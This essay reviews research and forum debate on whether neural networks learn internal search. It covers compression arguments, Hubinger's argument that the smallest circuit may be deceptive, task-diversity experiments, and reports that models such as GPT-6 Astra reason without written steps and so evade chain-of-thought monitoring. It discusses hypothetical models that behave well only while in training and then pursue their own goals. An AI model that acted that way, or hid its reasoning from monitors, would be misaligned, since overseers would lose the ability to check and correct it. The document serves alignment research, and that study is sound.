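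The measure also depends on smoothness. Jacot calls ease of computation and smoothness essentially "orthogonal", especially for functions with many inputs. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 is trivial to compute but not smooth, and the ResNet measure penalizes the jump. This supports half of Maxwell's objection, because a bias toward small norm still works against square waves. The theorem concerns the network that minimizes the measure, and Jacot leaves to future work a proof that gradient descent gets close to that network.

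If training does favor small circuits, it favors search less than the compression argument implies. Jacot notes that a preference for small circuits does worse than a preference for short programs on tasks where the best program runs for much longer than its length. The maze solver is such a program, since its text is only 1,300 bits but its circuit has 18 million operations. If storing one bit of a route takes about one operation, a route with 300 junctions takes about 300. The solver's circuit is then smaller than the stored routes only after about 60,000 mazes, whereas by description length the solver is already smaller at five.

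Hubinger and colleagues went further with a speculative conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. The maze example doesn't settle this, because although a table of routes is larger than the solver once there are enough mazes, some other circuit that doesn't search might be smaller than both. Checking would require finding the smallest circuit, and Jacot notes that no known algorithm does this much faster than brute force.

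## Can a network afford to search at run time?

Hubinger and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as training delegating part of the optimization to the network, which then does it each time it runs. They expected a penalty on run time to move some of that work back into training, where useful heuristics can be computed in advance. Their conjecture about the smallest circuit is the extreme case of this argument.

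Ordinary training doesn't penalize run time directly. A standard network performs the same number of operations on every input, whether its weights encode a search or a set of rules. But search uses up operations that could have done something else.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Direct optimization means computing the best answer for the situation at hand, when it comes up. A chess program that builds a tree of moves from the current position optimizes directly. In amortized optimization, training fits a function to many situations in advance, and the function then maps a new situation straight to an answer. If *L*(*s*, *a*) is the loss from giving answer *a* in situation *s*, the direct method solves

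*a*\*(*s*) = arg min over *a* of *L*(*s*, *a*)

every time a new *s* arrives. The amortized method solves a single, larger problem over the training situations *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on,

*φ*\* = arg min over *φ* of the average of *L*(*s*ᵢ, *f*_*φ*(*s*ᵢ))

and afterwards just evaluates *f* with the parameters *φ*\*.

Suppose a developer has a model that scores a chatbot's answers. The chatbot can write 100 answers to each question and return the highest-scoring one. This is direct optimization, and it takes 100 times the computation of writing one answer. The developer can instead use the scores to train the chatbot until its first answer usually scores high.

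Amortization saves computation when the network is used enough times. If a search takes a trillion operations, a trained network gives an equally good answer in a billion, and training takes 10¹⁸, the network uses less total computation after about a million questions. This assumes its answers stay equally good across those questions, which depends on how well it generalizes. A tree search can play chess given only the rules and enough computation, while an amortized player may need millions of training games and can fail in positions unlike any of them.

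Training a neural network is amortized optimization. The dispute about learned search is about whether the fitted function contains a direct optimizer. Many designs, such as AlphaZero, combine amortized and direct optimization. People also use both, driving to work out of habit but planning a route in an unfamiliar city.

Training can also precompute goals. Hubinger and colleagues point out that humans care directly about food, company and avoiding pain, which went along with reproduction in the past. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Caring about these proxies avoids that work and leaves more computation for planning. Hubinger and colleagues therefore argue that a penalty on run time may make mesa-optimizers rarer, but that those that do arise are more likely to pursue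 a proxy instead of the base objective.

### The smallest circuit

In 2018, Christiano had already asked in *Open question* whether the smallest circuit for a task could contain a daemon, meaning a goal-directed reasoner with its own goals. Someone who searches for an algorithm that has predicted well so far, and uses it to predict the future, may end up with a daemon. It predicts well at first because the search keeps only good predictors, but when conditions change, it may make predictions that serve its own goals instead. Christiano didn't know whether this was a real problem, but wanted a strong argument that it wasn't.

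A program that only pretends to cooperate has to keep checking whether it is still in training. An honest program doesn't need this check, so it should be smaller, which was a reason for hope.

In September 2019 Hubinger gave an argument against this hope. It begins with a set of *n* tasks, such as "here are some labeled pictures, now label this new one". Hubinger assumes that the smallest circuit that does well enough on average searches for a model that fits the examples and then runs that model. He also assumes that for at least one task the model it finds is deceptive, meaning that it behaves well in order to be selected and differently elsewhere. He then defines a single new task, which starts by picking one of the *n* tasks at random. A circuit *π* scores

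*V*(*π*) = (*V*₁(*π*) + … + *V*ₙ(*π*)) / *n*

on the new task. This is its average score on the old ones, so the smallest circuit that reaches a given score is the same in both cases. That circuit is deceptive whenever the new task picks the bad one.

The size penalty fails here because it applies only to the circuit that does the searching. A small procedure for finding models won't necessarily find small ones, and Hubinger thought the procedure would probably choose among models at least partly by simplicity.

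The argument assumes that the smallest circuit can search for models, which contradicts the June conjecture that the smallest circuit is never a mesa-optimizer. A commenter also noticed that the proof never uses the assumption about search. The proof shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then the smallest circuit for some single task is deceptive too. It assumes that such a set exists, which is the important question.

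Another commenter doubted that a network trained to be fast would search at run time. The commenter thought the pressure for speed would remove unnecessary computation, including the search, and leave only its correct result. In a predictable environment, a program needs to store only the moves on the best path. Hubinger replied that every entry in a table adds to the size of a circuit, which puts large tables at a disadvantage. There are too many bowl-shaped functions, for example, to store the lowest point of each, and he would be surprised if anything found it much faster than stepping downhill. The commenter agreed about tables but still expected the fastest program to be a combination of very good heuristics. The commenter thought people use machine learning when they don't know enough about a problem to write those heuristics down.

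A circuit can reproduce *t* steps of a simple computer with roughly *t*² operations, while a table for inputs of *n* bits needs about 2ⁿ entries. The search therefore has the smaller circuit if it takes fewer than about 2^(*n*/2) steps, which is about 1,000 steps for 20-bit inputs and 10¹⁵ for 100-bit inputs. Searches easily beat tables on long inputs, but this doesn't tell us whether they beat heuristics, and nobody in the exchange could show that either way.

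### A fixed budget

A network's size is fixed before training starts, and gradient descent optimizes for performance within that size, not for the smallest circuit. In 2022 Ivan Vendrov based an argument on this in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*.

Vendrov thought people expect short search procedures because human programmers write them. A programmer's time is usually more valuable than a computer's, so programmers look for the shortest program that solves the problem exactly. Without limits on computation, the shortest program is usually a search. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order. It may be the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten cards.

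Vendrov imagines a network that can take at most 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training must find the parameters that give the best approximate answer within those limits. A search uses operations and memory that could instead run a better policy, and he doubts that gradient descent favors short descriptions enough to make up for this, if it favors them at all. If he is right, the "compression trick" of replacing a policy with a search for that policy stops working.

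In chess, if each player has 30 options per turn, looking four moves ahead leads to 30⁴ = 810,000 positions. Vendrov's network has 5 billion operations, or about 6,000 per position. Running the whole network on each position would take 810,000 passes. Memory is an even tighter limit. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions, so recording one takes at least 133 bits, and the network's 100 kilobytes can hold only about 6,000 of them. A program can save memory by examining positions one after another, but the network has only 50 sequential steps.

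Heuristics can make the search far smaller. A network that considers only the three most promising moves at each of four turns has 81 positions to examine. This works only if the right move is usually among the three. If it is among them 90% of the time, independently at each turn, the search includes all four moves of the best line 66% of the time. Most of the skill is then in the heuristics that pick the three moves, which Vendrov would count in favor of his view.

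The limit on sequential steps matters even more in mazes. The solver that marks cells outward from the entrance advances one cell per round, so 50 rounds can't reach an exit that is 1,000 cells away. A faster method starts with a table of which pairs of cells are within one step of each other, then works out which are within two, four, and eight, so that ten rounds cover 1,024 steps. But each round has to try every cell as a midpoint between every pair. In a 60 × 60 maze, one round takes about 47 billion operations, more than 400 times what Vendrov's network can do in one step.

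Vendrov thought training might still favor search in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. Such a maze has no shortcuts, so no policy does better than search, and a bias toward simplicity could then favor search. His argument covers only search, and he allowed that training might produce systems that steer toward goals by control, as a thermostat does on a small scale.

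Because of the exceptions, the argument supports few conclusions about search in general. It shows that search has to be worth its computation on a given task, and how often that happens depends on how many regularities the task has.

### Copies of a procedure

Wentworth replied within days that the critics were picturing an inefficient kind of search, one that generates complete plans and throws out the bad ones. People rarely plan like that. Someone who wants to buy groceries looks for a free hour first, because time is scarce, and then picks a shop near where they will be. If a plan involves five choices with ten options each, there are 100,000 possible plans, but a planner who settles the choices one by one looks at only 50 options. This works when the choices barely affect each other, or when the planner settles the most restrictive ones first.

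Wentworth extended the compression argument with general methods for generating heuristics and a procedure that can call itself on subproblems. Both reduce the computation that search requires. Vendrov accepted the argument about heuristics but thought the argument from subproblems applied only to recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at successive steps. The transformers of 2022 were not recurrent in this sense.

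In a network without loops, each layer has its own weights. A procedure that repeats 50 times needs up to 50 copies, one per layer, which somewhat weakens the compression argument. The maze solver in that argument took 1,300 bits, which was shorter than the stored routes for five or more mazes. Fifty full copies would take 65,000 bits, which is longer than the stored routes for up to 216 mazes. The actual length would be smaller, since each layer needs only the part of the procedure that does a single round, but a loop written in one line of a program can still take up most of a transformer's layers.

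Vendrov also doubted Wentworth's claim that training favors compact algorithms because they leave more parameters free. If that were true, he argued, a model like GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, should be shrinkable by a factor of 10 to 100. In practice, performance dropped sharply after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, answered that having half the directions in parameter space free would already be a lot, and that free directions need not line up with individual parameters. In the network that scores red doors, for example, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the score unchanged, but deleting either weight changes it, so shrinking a model is a poor test of how much freedom its parameters have.

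### Two meanings of "search"

For Vendrov, a search evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best one, and the more candidates it evaluates, the more search-like it is. Demski called this selection, as opposed to control. Wentworth defines general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs. It takes a problem or goal from a broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal.

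Both definitions include the standard route-finding algorithm A\*, which explores first where a heuristic suggests the goal is close, but they classify many other systems differently. Wentworth treats human planning as a central example of search. Vendrov guessed that when people solve a problem, they directly evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities and otherwise rely on abstractions and analogies, which he called "not very search-like". He also thought Wentworth's definition would have to include Gauss-Jordan elimination, which he found strange to call a search because it solves a set of linear equations exactly without trying any candidate solutions. When another commenter complained that the definition seemed to cover lookup tables, Wentworth replied that it excluded methods specific to a small number of problems.

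Vendrov and a commenter disagreed about whether AlphaZero's network searches when run without its tree search, though the disagreement had little to do with the facts. Vendrov expected that it didn't, but the case confused him because the network had been trained to imitate the results of a search. The commenter thought that it definitely did, and that it was probably the clearest example among the systems of the time. They agreed that they probably defined search differently. The commenter added that if networks fail to learn search in the narrow sense, this isn't very interesting for alignment. Vendrov answered that he meant something less literal than listing solutions. He was asking whether a system behaves as though it were iterating over solutions, especially outside its training.

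Vendrov's argument about computation is strongest against search that evaluates many candidates. It is much weaker against a system that breaks a problem into parts and compares a few options for each. The 2019 definition requires a search through a space of options, which is closer to Vendrov's meaning. But the compression argument relies on generality, because a procedure saves space only if it handles many problems, and that fits Wentworth's meaning better. So Vendrov may be right that networks won't examine thousands of options in a single pass, and training may still favor a general planner, as Wentworth argues. Such a planner could still pursue the wrong objective.

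### Room to write

Hubinger and colleagues had anticipated one way around a fixed budget, which they called statefulness: the ability to save information and recall it later. A network that can store intermediate results doesn't have to finish the whole computation at once. They thought this would make a complex optimization process easier to implement and so expected it to favor mesa-optimization. Their simple example of a stateful network was the recurrent network.

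Language models acquired a version of this ability when they began to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. They produce text one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next pass through the network. A model with 50 layers that writes 1,000 pieces has up to 50,000 steps in sequence instead of 50, without any new parameters. Every pass uses the same weights, so a procedure that the model repeats in writing needs only one copy in the weights. A transformer that writes out its reasoning is therefore recurrent in the sense that Vendrov thought mattered.

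Only limited information carries over from one pass to the next. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits. A layer can also use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but not what higher layers computed. Any chain of reasoning longer than the stack of layers must therefore go through the text.

This leaves room for small searches. A model that solves a puzzle in writing can try an approach, notice that it fails, and go back and try another. It is then searching over candidates, using a procedure nobody wrote for it. If each attempt takes 200 words, 10,000 words allow 50 attempts, which is about as many possibilities as Vendrov thought people consider. Examining 810,000 positions this way would take 162 million words. A model that needs a search that large can write a program to do it, if it has access to a computer. Vendrov also speculated that an AI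 that writes code to solve problems may be more dangerous than an agent trained end to end, because it would share programmers' bias toward explicit search for simple objectives.

Written reasoning also lets developers use more computation at run time in place of some training. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes how a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons less. The 2019 toy model similarly divides optimization between the training process and the network, but in that model training finds the best division. With written reasoning, developers choose the division, and they can change it after training by letting the model write more.

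A written search has a safety advantage over one inside a single pass, because it leaves a record that people can read. Korbak and colleagues' *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends monitoring chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that the opportunity to do so may be fragile. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's evaluations, monitors that read the reasoning outperform monitors given only actions, and longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor.

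### Hard problems without written steps

Researchers measure how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning by asking for an immediate answer. The model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on problems that the model solves half the time. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reported in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on mathematics problems, and that the figure had been doubling every nine months. Repeating the problem in the prompt improved performance substantially. Repetition lets the network do more computation in parallel but adds no layers, so the number of sequential steps can't have been the only limit on these models.

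OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was far ahead of this trend. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that without written working, Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was at most about 6 minutes. At one doubling every nine months, that increase would have taken about two years. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar result on a wider set of tasks, with a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that models would reach 30 minutes at the end of the decade.

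One likely reason is a change in architecture. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes press reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", and *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions reports that it is a looped transformer. Such a network runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces any text. A 50-layer network that runs all its layers four times performs 200 sequential steps with the same parameters, and a procedure that runs across several passes needs only one copy. In 2022 Vendrov called it plausible that recurrent architectures would come back. If the reports are right, they have, and his strongest reasons to doubt learned search in transformers are weaker for the newest models than for those he was writing about.

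Better training on ordinary text also helps models reason without written steps. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that models do this better if their base model has lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. They also found that some architectural changes helped. draganover collected further evidence that perplexity and this ability are strongly correlated.

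These results have worried people who rely on reading a model's reasoning. Greenblatt found it extremely concerning that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head" (quoted in TNW, 2026). AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

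It is less clear what the results imply about learned search. A network might predict text better because training has precomputed more, so that it can recall a ready-made method for a problem it once had to work out. This would be amortization, which is compatible with Vendrov's argument. The network might also have learned better procedures to run within a forward pass, possibly including searches.

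The tasks on which Astra improved are a little more informative. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports much higher performance on tasks that need sequential reasoning, including puzzles, hashing and look-ups where each answer determines what to look up next. Rules that all apply at once can't do such a look-up, so the network must be carrying intermediate results from step to step. But following a chain of twenty references takes twenty steps without any choice between alternatives, so it doesn't require search. Puzzles are more likely to involve search, since people often solve them by trial and error, although a network might solve them by applying one deduction after another. Astra can perform enough sequential steps for a modest search, but its scores don't show that it uses them for one.

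## Does task diversity produce a general method?

The toy model of task diversity divides the work done in training among the task instances because it assumes that each one needs a completely distinct policy. A commenter on the forum version of Hubinger and colleagues' argument pointed out that this assumption often fails for real tasks. When it fails, more tasks might favor more work during training instead of more search at run time.

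### One policy for many tasks

The commenter's example was pretraining, in which developers train a network on a broad mix of data so that it can later learn a specific task from a small amount. The more tasks they have in mind, the more often they can reuse the network, which justifies more pretraining. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, was trained only to predict the next piece of text, but it did very well across tasks with "the exact same prediction-policy". The commenter wasn't completely sure about the point.

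A small change to the toy model shows how much it could matter. Suppose that a share *s* of every bit of tuning helps all *N* instances, while the rest helps only one. Each instance then receives

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*) + *x*

bits. If *f*(*x*) = *x*² as before, the best amount of search is 1 / (2(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)). With no sharing this is still *N*/2, or 50 bits at a hundred instances. With *s* = 0.1 it is 4.6 bits at a hundred instances, and it never rises above 5 however many instances there are. For *P* = 10,000, those 4.6 bits of search add only about 2 bits to a total of 1,090. Even a modest overlap between tasks removes most of the effect of diversity.

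Sharing also strengthens the case for amortization, since every task benefits from the same training.

The objection leaves open what the shared policy is. "Predict the next word" is a single policy only in the sense that "find the way out" is a single policy for every maze. GPT-2 still had to produce different text after a news report than after a request for a summary, so something in the network had to turn each input into suitable behavior. That could have been a large stock of shared rules or a general procedure, possibly involving search, for working out what each input required. GPT-2's scores on many tasks can't show which it was.

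### Learning faster than gradient descent

Shah drew a different conclusion from the variety of tasks. In June 2020 he commented on a forum post by Alex Flint, who had defined an optimizing system by its results, as one that tends to reach a small set of target states from many starting points, even if disturbed on the way. Shah called a program an optimizing AI if adding it to the environment of some interesting task, such as building a chair, creates such a system. He considered its intelligence more general the more tasks it can solve, the more varied they are, and the better it does on them.

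He argued that deep learning needs too many examples to master every task separately, because a new network trained for each task would have to relearn how the world works. He concluded that deep learning can't reach human performance this way, and that if it leads to AGI, it will do so by producing a new system that can take on the tasks itself. The 70% estimate that Shah had given AI Impacts in 2019 was based on a similar picture, in which developers train an AI on a huge variety of tasks.

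Suppose gradient descent needs a million examples to learn a task from scratch and a person needs twenty. An AI that matches people on a task nobody prepared it for has only about twenty examples, so most of the learning has to happen some other way. The trained network might do it, using what it has already learned about the world. But gradient descent may need far fewer examples when it starts from a pretrained network that already knows a great deal, so developers could adapt the network to each new task with a little more training. Shah's argument is strong against training from scratch on every task but weaker against fine-tuning a pretrained network.

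His second reason was that the real world is complicated and noisy, so most economically useful tasks need a system that keeps correcting its course. People will probably find it easier to write an algorithm that finds such a system than to write the system directly.

Neither reason involves search. Shah found "search" and "mesa-objective" less natural in this framework, which he considered a point in the framework's favor. He also thought the argument implied little about what the resulting AI would optimize for, since it might take its task from human instructions. Another commenter imagined a giant model that learns to predict text and other data, plus a small interface, perhaps written by hand, that queries the model to decide what to do. The commenter thought the two together might amount to an AGI but didn't think this seemed like mesa-optimization. Shah agreed that it didn't fit the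 2019 definition, but he disliked that definition. He usually used "mesa-optimization" to mean that running the network produces a computation that does "reasoning".

### A learning algorithm inside a learning algorithm

Hubinger and colleagues pointed to meta-learning as the existing research that seemed closest to producing mesa-optimizers. In meta-learning, researchers train a system on many related tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. The 2019 paper cites Wang and colleagues, who claimed that their network had to be running its own learning procedure, because it could solve extremely varied environments without retraining. It also cites Duan and colleagues, who trained a network with a reinforcement learning algorithm and claimed that the network itself did reinforcement learning.

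In August 2020 a forum post, *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, prompted a long discussion of this kind of result. Researchers had used reinforcement learning to train recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. After the researchers stopped changing the weights, the networks still got better at each new task while working on it. Whatever they learned about a new task had to be in their activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs.

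The tasks were bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and has to balance trying them out against sticking with the one that seems best. Each episode has a new set of payoffs.

Shah didn't find the result surprising. An agent that doesn't know which option pays best has to look at its rewards to find out, much as an agent playing Pong has to look at the ball. He thought the result was "~zero evidence" that a network's weights would encode a search algorithm. As for whether a network could learn without gradient descent, he couldn't imagine an intelligent system trained by reinforcement learning that lacked that ability.

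Nevan Wichers, another commenter, described a simple rule that would produce similar behavior when the options are pictures. Ninety percent of the time, the agent chooses the picture that earned the most in the last ten steps, and otherwise it chooses a picture at random. Suppose one picture pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%. At first the agent guesses and wins half the time. Once the better picture has earned more in the last ten steps, the agent chooses it 95% of the time and wins 77% of the time. The agent needs only a short memory and a comparison of two totals, and its weights never change.

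Demski agreed that behavior like this might be control in the sense of *Selection vs Control*, so a network could have learned to learn without learning to search. Demski still found a learned reinforcement learning algorithm more worrying than a thermostat or a bag of heuristics, because it could adapt to new situations and come up with novel behavior. Demski concluded that the networks were only slight evidence for mesa-optimization, but thinking the issue through made Demski expect inner alignment problems to be considerably more common.

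Demski suggested that training might build a second learning algorithm, despite already having one, because rewards are too rare for the outer algorithm to learn quickly or because its learning rate, the size of its steps, suits the situation badly. Hubinger added that the outer algorithm can change the network only after the network has acted, so the network has to learn by itself anything it needs to learn during an episode.

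One commenter doubted Hubinger's explanation because they would expect an inner learner to appear even if the training algorithm updated the weights after every step. They thought weights were a poor place to keep running totals. A bandit player needs only a few such totals, which activations can store in any convenient form, while gradient descent has to change the weights in small local steps. Another commenter thought inner learners appear because they can specialize. OpenAI's Dactyl project used a general reinforcement learning algorithm to train a network that could adapt to many possible robot hands. The commenter guessed that this network adapted several orders of magnitude faster than the general algorithm would have. The network would be useless for learning Dota 2, though, which the general algorithm could also learn.

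On the specialization account, training on varied robot hands produces a method that generalizes across hands but is otherwise very narrow. If so, how general a learned method becomes would depend on which tasks developers include, as well as how many.

Demski also questioned whether every network that improves after training is really learning. Suppose a network predicts the weather in a place where rain comes in long runs. After one rainy day it predicts more rain, and its forecasts improve as the rain continues, but it is only applying a fixed fact about the local climate. If wet and dry days instead alternate in some periods and come in streaks in others, the network has to infer the current pattern from recent days. Demski thought that with enough patterns, a general way of adapting may be easier to learn than all the specific things to adapt to.

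The same question arose about GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which got better at a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. The blogger Nostalgebraist had argued that GPT-3 probably learned arithmetic in training rather than from the examples, and used them to recognize that the current task was arithmetic. Demski thought the difference between recognizing a task learned earlier and learning a new one was meaningful but very fuzzy at the edges.

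### What an optimal learner computes

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested more directly what such networks learn, by comparing meta-trained networks with the best possible learners for the same tasks. Vladimir Mikulik had also co-written the 2019 paper.

A Bayes-optimal learner starts with the correct probabilities for the tasks it may face, revises them as evidence arrives, and makes the prediction or choice with the best expected result. Suppose that someone picks a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, the optimal prediction for the next toss is

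(*h* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After heads, tails and heads, for example, the predicted probability of heads on the next toss is 3/5. The learner can forget the order of the tosses because it needs only the counts of heads and tails.

The researchers used ten prediction tasks of this general kind and four bandit problems with two options each. Each 20-step episode began with a fresh draw, such as a new coin, so the networks almost never saw the same task twice. The networks were small and recurrent, with 32 units per layer for prediction and 256 for the bandits. After training, their behavior was virtually indistinguishable from that of the optimal learners. In one prediction task and one bandit problem, the networks continued to do well when run for 30 steps, though their training episodes had lasted only 20.

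The researchers also fitted a function that translated a network's memory at each moment into the optimal learner's record. The translated record almost always led to the same output. The reverse translation was less accurate. The researchers suspected that the networks kept more information than they needed, so that heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads might leave different traces in a network's memory but give the optimal learner the same record. Nothing in training pushed the networks to discard the extra information.

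These networks had learned a general method, since it worked on coins and bandits they had never seen. The coin formula, however, doesn't compare alternatives. Bandits are less clear because the player has to choose, and it could do this by simulating future pulls, though it doesn't have to. With two options and pulls that either win or lose, the player's record consists of four counts, the wins and losses for each option. Over 20 steps there are only 8,855 possible records on which it must choose, so a table with one move for each record is enough for perfect play.

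The table grows quickly with the number of options, and ten options would take about 69 billion entries. A mathematical result from the 1970s removes the need for such a table when the options are independent and later rewards count for less. Each option has a score, called its Gittins index, that depends only on its own record, and the best choice is always the option with the highest score. If all the options come from the same distribution, one table with 210 scores covers every record of up to 19 pulls. Mikulik and colleagues used precomputed Gittins indices for their optimal player. A network that did the same would only compare stored scores, which is at most a very shallow search, because all the reasoning about future pulls would have been done in advance.

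So a general method can be the result of a search that a person or a training process has already done. Mikulik and colleagues chose tasks with known optimal solutions, and cautioned that in more complex cases a network might be unable to represent the optimal solution or training might not converge to it. Solutions to bandit problems with independent options are also unusually easy to precompute. Most planning problems have no equivalent of the Gittins index.

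### From memorizing to a general rule

Mikulik and colleagues gave their networks an unlimited supply of tasks. To see what diversity does, researchers have to limit the number of tasks and vary it, as Raventós and colleagues did in 2023 with linear regression. Their networks saw pairs of inputs and outputs and had to predict the next output. Networks trained on more regression problems did better on new ones.

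Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reproduced this effect in three settings. One was linear regression, and another required networks to label a noisy item by finding its match earlier in the input. The simplest used urns filled with balls of several types, usually eight. The researchers generated *D* random urns. For each training example, they picked one urn and drew a sequence of balls from it, putting each ball back. They trained a transformer to predict the next ball in these sequences, varying *D* and the length of training.

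They compared the transformers with two idealized predictors. The memorizing predictor averages the predictions of the *D* training urns, weighting each urn by how likely it is that the balls came from it. The generalizing predictor allows for any possible urn and predicts from the counts so far, with one added to each, as in the coin formula.

Suppose there are two colors and two training urns, one 20% red and the other 70% red. A network is then tested on a new urn that is half red, and 50 of the first 100 balls are red. The memorizing predictor calculates that the 70% urn is about 800,000 times as likely as the 20% urn, so it predicts red with a probability of 70%. The generalizing predictor gives 51/102, or 50%. More balls would only increase the memorizing predictor's confidence in the wrong urn. On the two training urns, however, it does better than the generalizing predictor because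 it needs only a few balls to identify the urn.

With few urns, the transformers behaved like the memorizing predictor, but with many they behaved like the generalizing one, even though memorizing would have given a lower training error. For intermediate numbers of urns, the networks started close to the generalizing predictor and drifted toward the memorizing one as training continued. The same pattern appeared in the other two settings.

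Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between error and complexity. If *t* is the number of training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favor of memorizing is

*γ* *t*^(1 − *α*) Δ*L* − Δ*K*

Δ*L* is how much lower the memorizing predictor's error is on the training tasks. Δ*K* is a penalty for how much longer its description is. To estimate description length, the researchers compressed each predictor's code and data with several standard compression programs and used the smallest result. They raised each length to a power *β*, which sets how heavily a network penalizes complexity. *α* and *γ* describe how quickly evidence builds up during training.

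The memorizing predictor has to store every urn, so Δ*K* grows with *D*, while the generalizing rule stays the same length. Early in training the penalty dominates and the network generalizes. Later the memorizing predictor's lower error can outweigh the penalty, and the network memorizes. The switch comes when the two terms are equal. If *α* is 0.5, *γ*Δ*L* is 1 and Δ*K* is 100, that happens after 10,000 steps, since the square root of 10,000 is 100. If more urns double Δ*K*, it happens after 40,000 steps. More urns also bring the two predictors' answers closer together, and if that halves Δ*L* as well, the switch comes after 160,000 steps.

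The researchers fitted only *α*, *β* and *γ*, and the formula closely predicted the transformers' outputs, including under conditions they had not used for fitting. Across 72 maps of networks with different widths, input lengths and task sizes, the average *R*² for regression was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. The average rank correlation for urns was also 0.97, and predicted and actual labels agreed 92% of the time in the matching task.

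The number of tasks a network needs to become general depends on how long it is trained. Raventós and colleagues had claimed that with enough tasks, further training only brings a network closer to the general solution. But Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks drift slowly toward memorizing even with many tasks, though the switch might take so long that it never happens in practice.

### Larger networks and longer training

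This is good evidence for part of Hubinger and colleagues' case. Diversity pushed networks away from stored answers, apparently because a general rule is shorter than a long list of answers. The evidence also fits the toy model's prediction that, for a given set of tasks, more training favors tuning for each task.

Other results from the same experiments fit the critics' view better. Transformers with wider layers memorized more, and the fitted complexity penalty *β* fell exponentially with width. This matches Shah's prediction that a larger network would have less need for a compact general procedure. Hubinger had inferred the opposite from double descent, but his inference covers only networks that already fit their data perfectly. In these experiments the memorizing solution had a lower training error, so a larger network or a longer run could make more use of it.

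Wurgaft and colleagues list other limits. Only two predictors mattered in their settings, and the formula describes behavior on training tasks, not new ones. They also assumed a simple relation between the length of a predictor's code and how hard the predictor is for a transformer to implement, and thought other researchers could improve on this assumption.

### General methods that don't search

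The urn experiment separates search from generality, the ability to work on tasks outside the training set. The 2019 arguments tend to group the two together, but the examples so far include methods with both, with only one, and with neither.

| Method | Works on new tasks? | Compares alternatives at run time? |
|---|---|---|
| A stored route for each maze | No | No |
| Memorizing predictor for urns | No | Yes, it weighs the stored urns |
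| Counting rule for urns | Yes | No |
| Right hand on the wall | Yes, if all the walls connect | No |
| Marking cells outward from the entrance | Yes | Yes, it explores many routes |

In the urn experiment, greater task diversity moved networks from a method that weighs alternatives to one that doesn't. The alternatives were explanations of the data, not actions. The result depends on how easy the urn task is, since counting is already known to be optimal and is a very short rule.

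Linear regression is harder to classify. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, which finds the line that best fits the examples while keeping its coefficients small. A network could calculate the answer from a formula, or it could start with a guess and improve it in steps, which would be a small optimization process with an explicit objective. Both methods give the same predictions, so the transformers' close match to ridge regression can't show which one they used.

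The urns also had much in common, because the researchers generated them all in the same way. If the tasks had nothing in common, no general rule would exist and a network could only memorize. The toy model assumes completely distinct policies. This fits neither case well, because a search that works on every task is something the tasks have in common.

Mazes would be a better test of the 2019 argument, because no known formula gives the shortest route through an arbitrary maze. Researchers could train a network on many mazes, then test it on mazes with free-standing blocks of wall, where following the right-hand wall can fail. If it solved those too, it might have learned to search or found a better rule, and researchers would have to look inside the network to tell which.

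## What has been found inside networks that plan

Researchers have looked for search mostly in networks that play chess or Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Looking ahead should help in both games.

### What would count as search

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes plans from search. A plan is a sequence of actions an agent intends to take, so a network that has memorized one route through a maze has a plan but doesn't search.

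Four findings would together make a good case that a network searches:

- Its activations encode future moves or positions. Researchers check this with a probe, a small classifier that they train to read one fact off the activations. A probe may work the fact out by itself, so they also try it on the raw input or on a network with random weights.
- Editing the encoded plan changes what the network does. Otherwise the plan could be a by-product that has no influence on the output.
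- The network plays better when it gets more computation on the same position.
- The network represents alternatives and keeps the one with the better predicted outcome.

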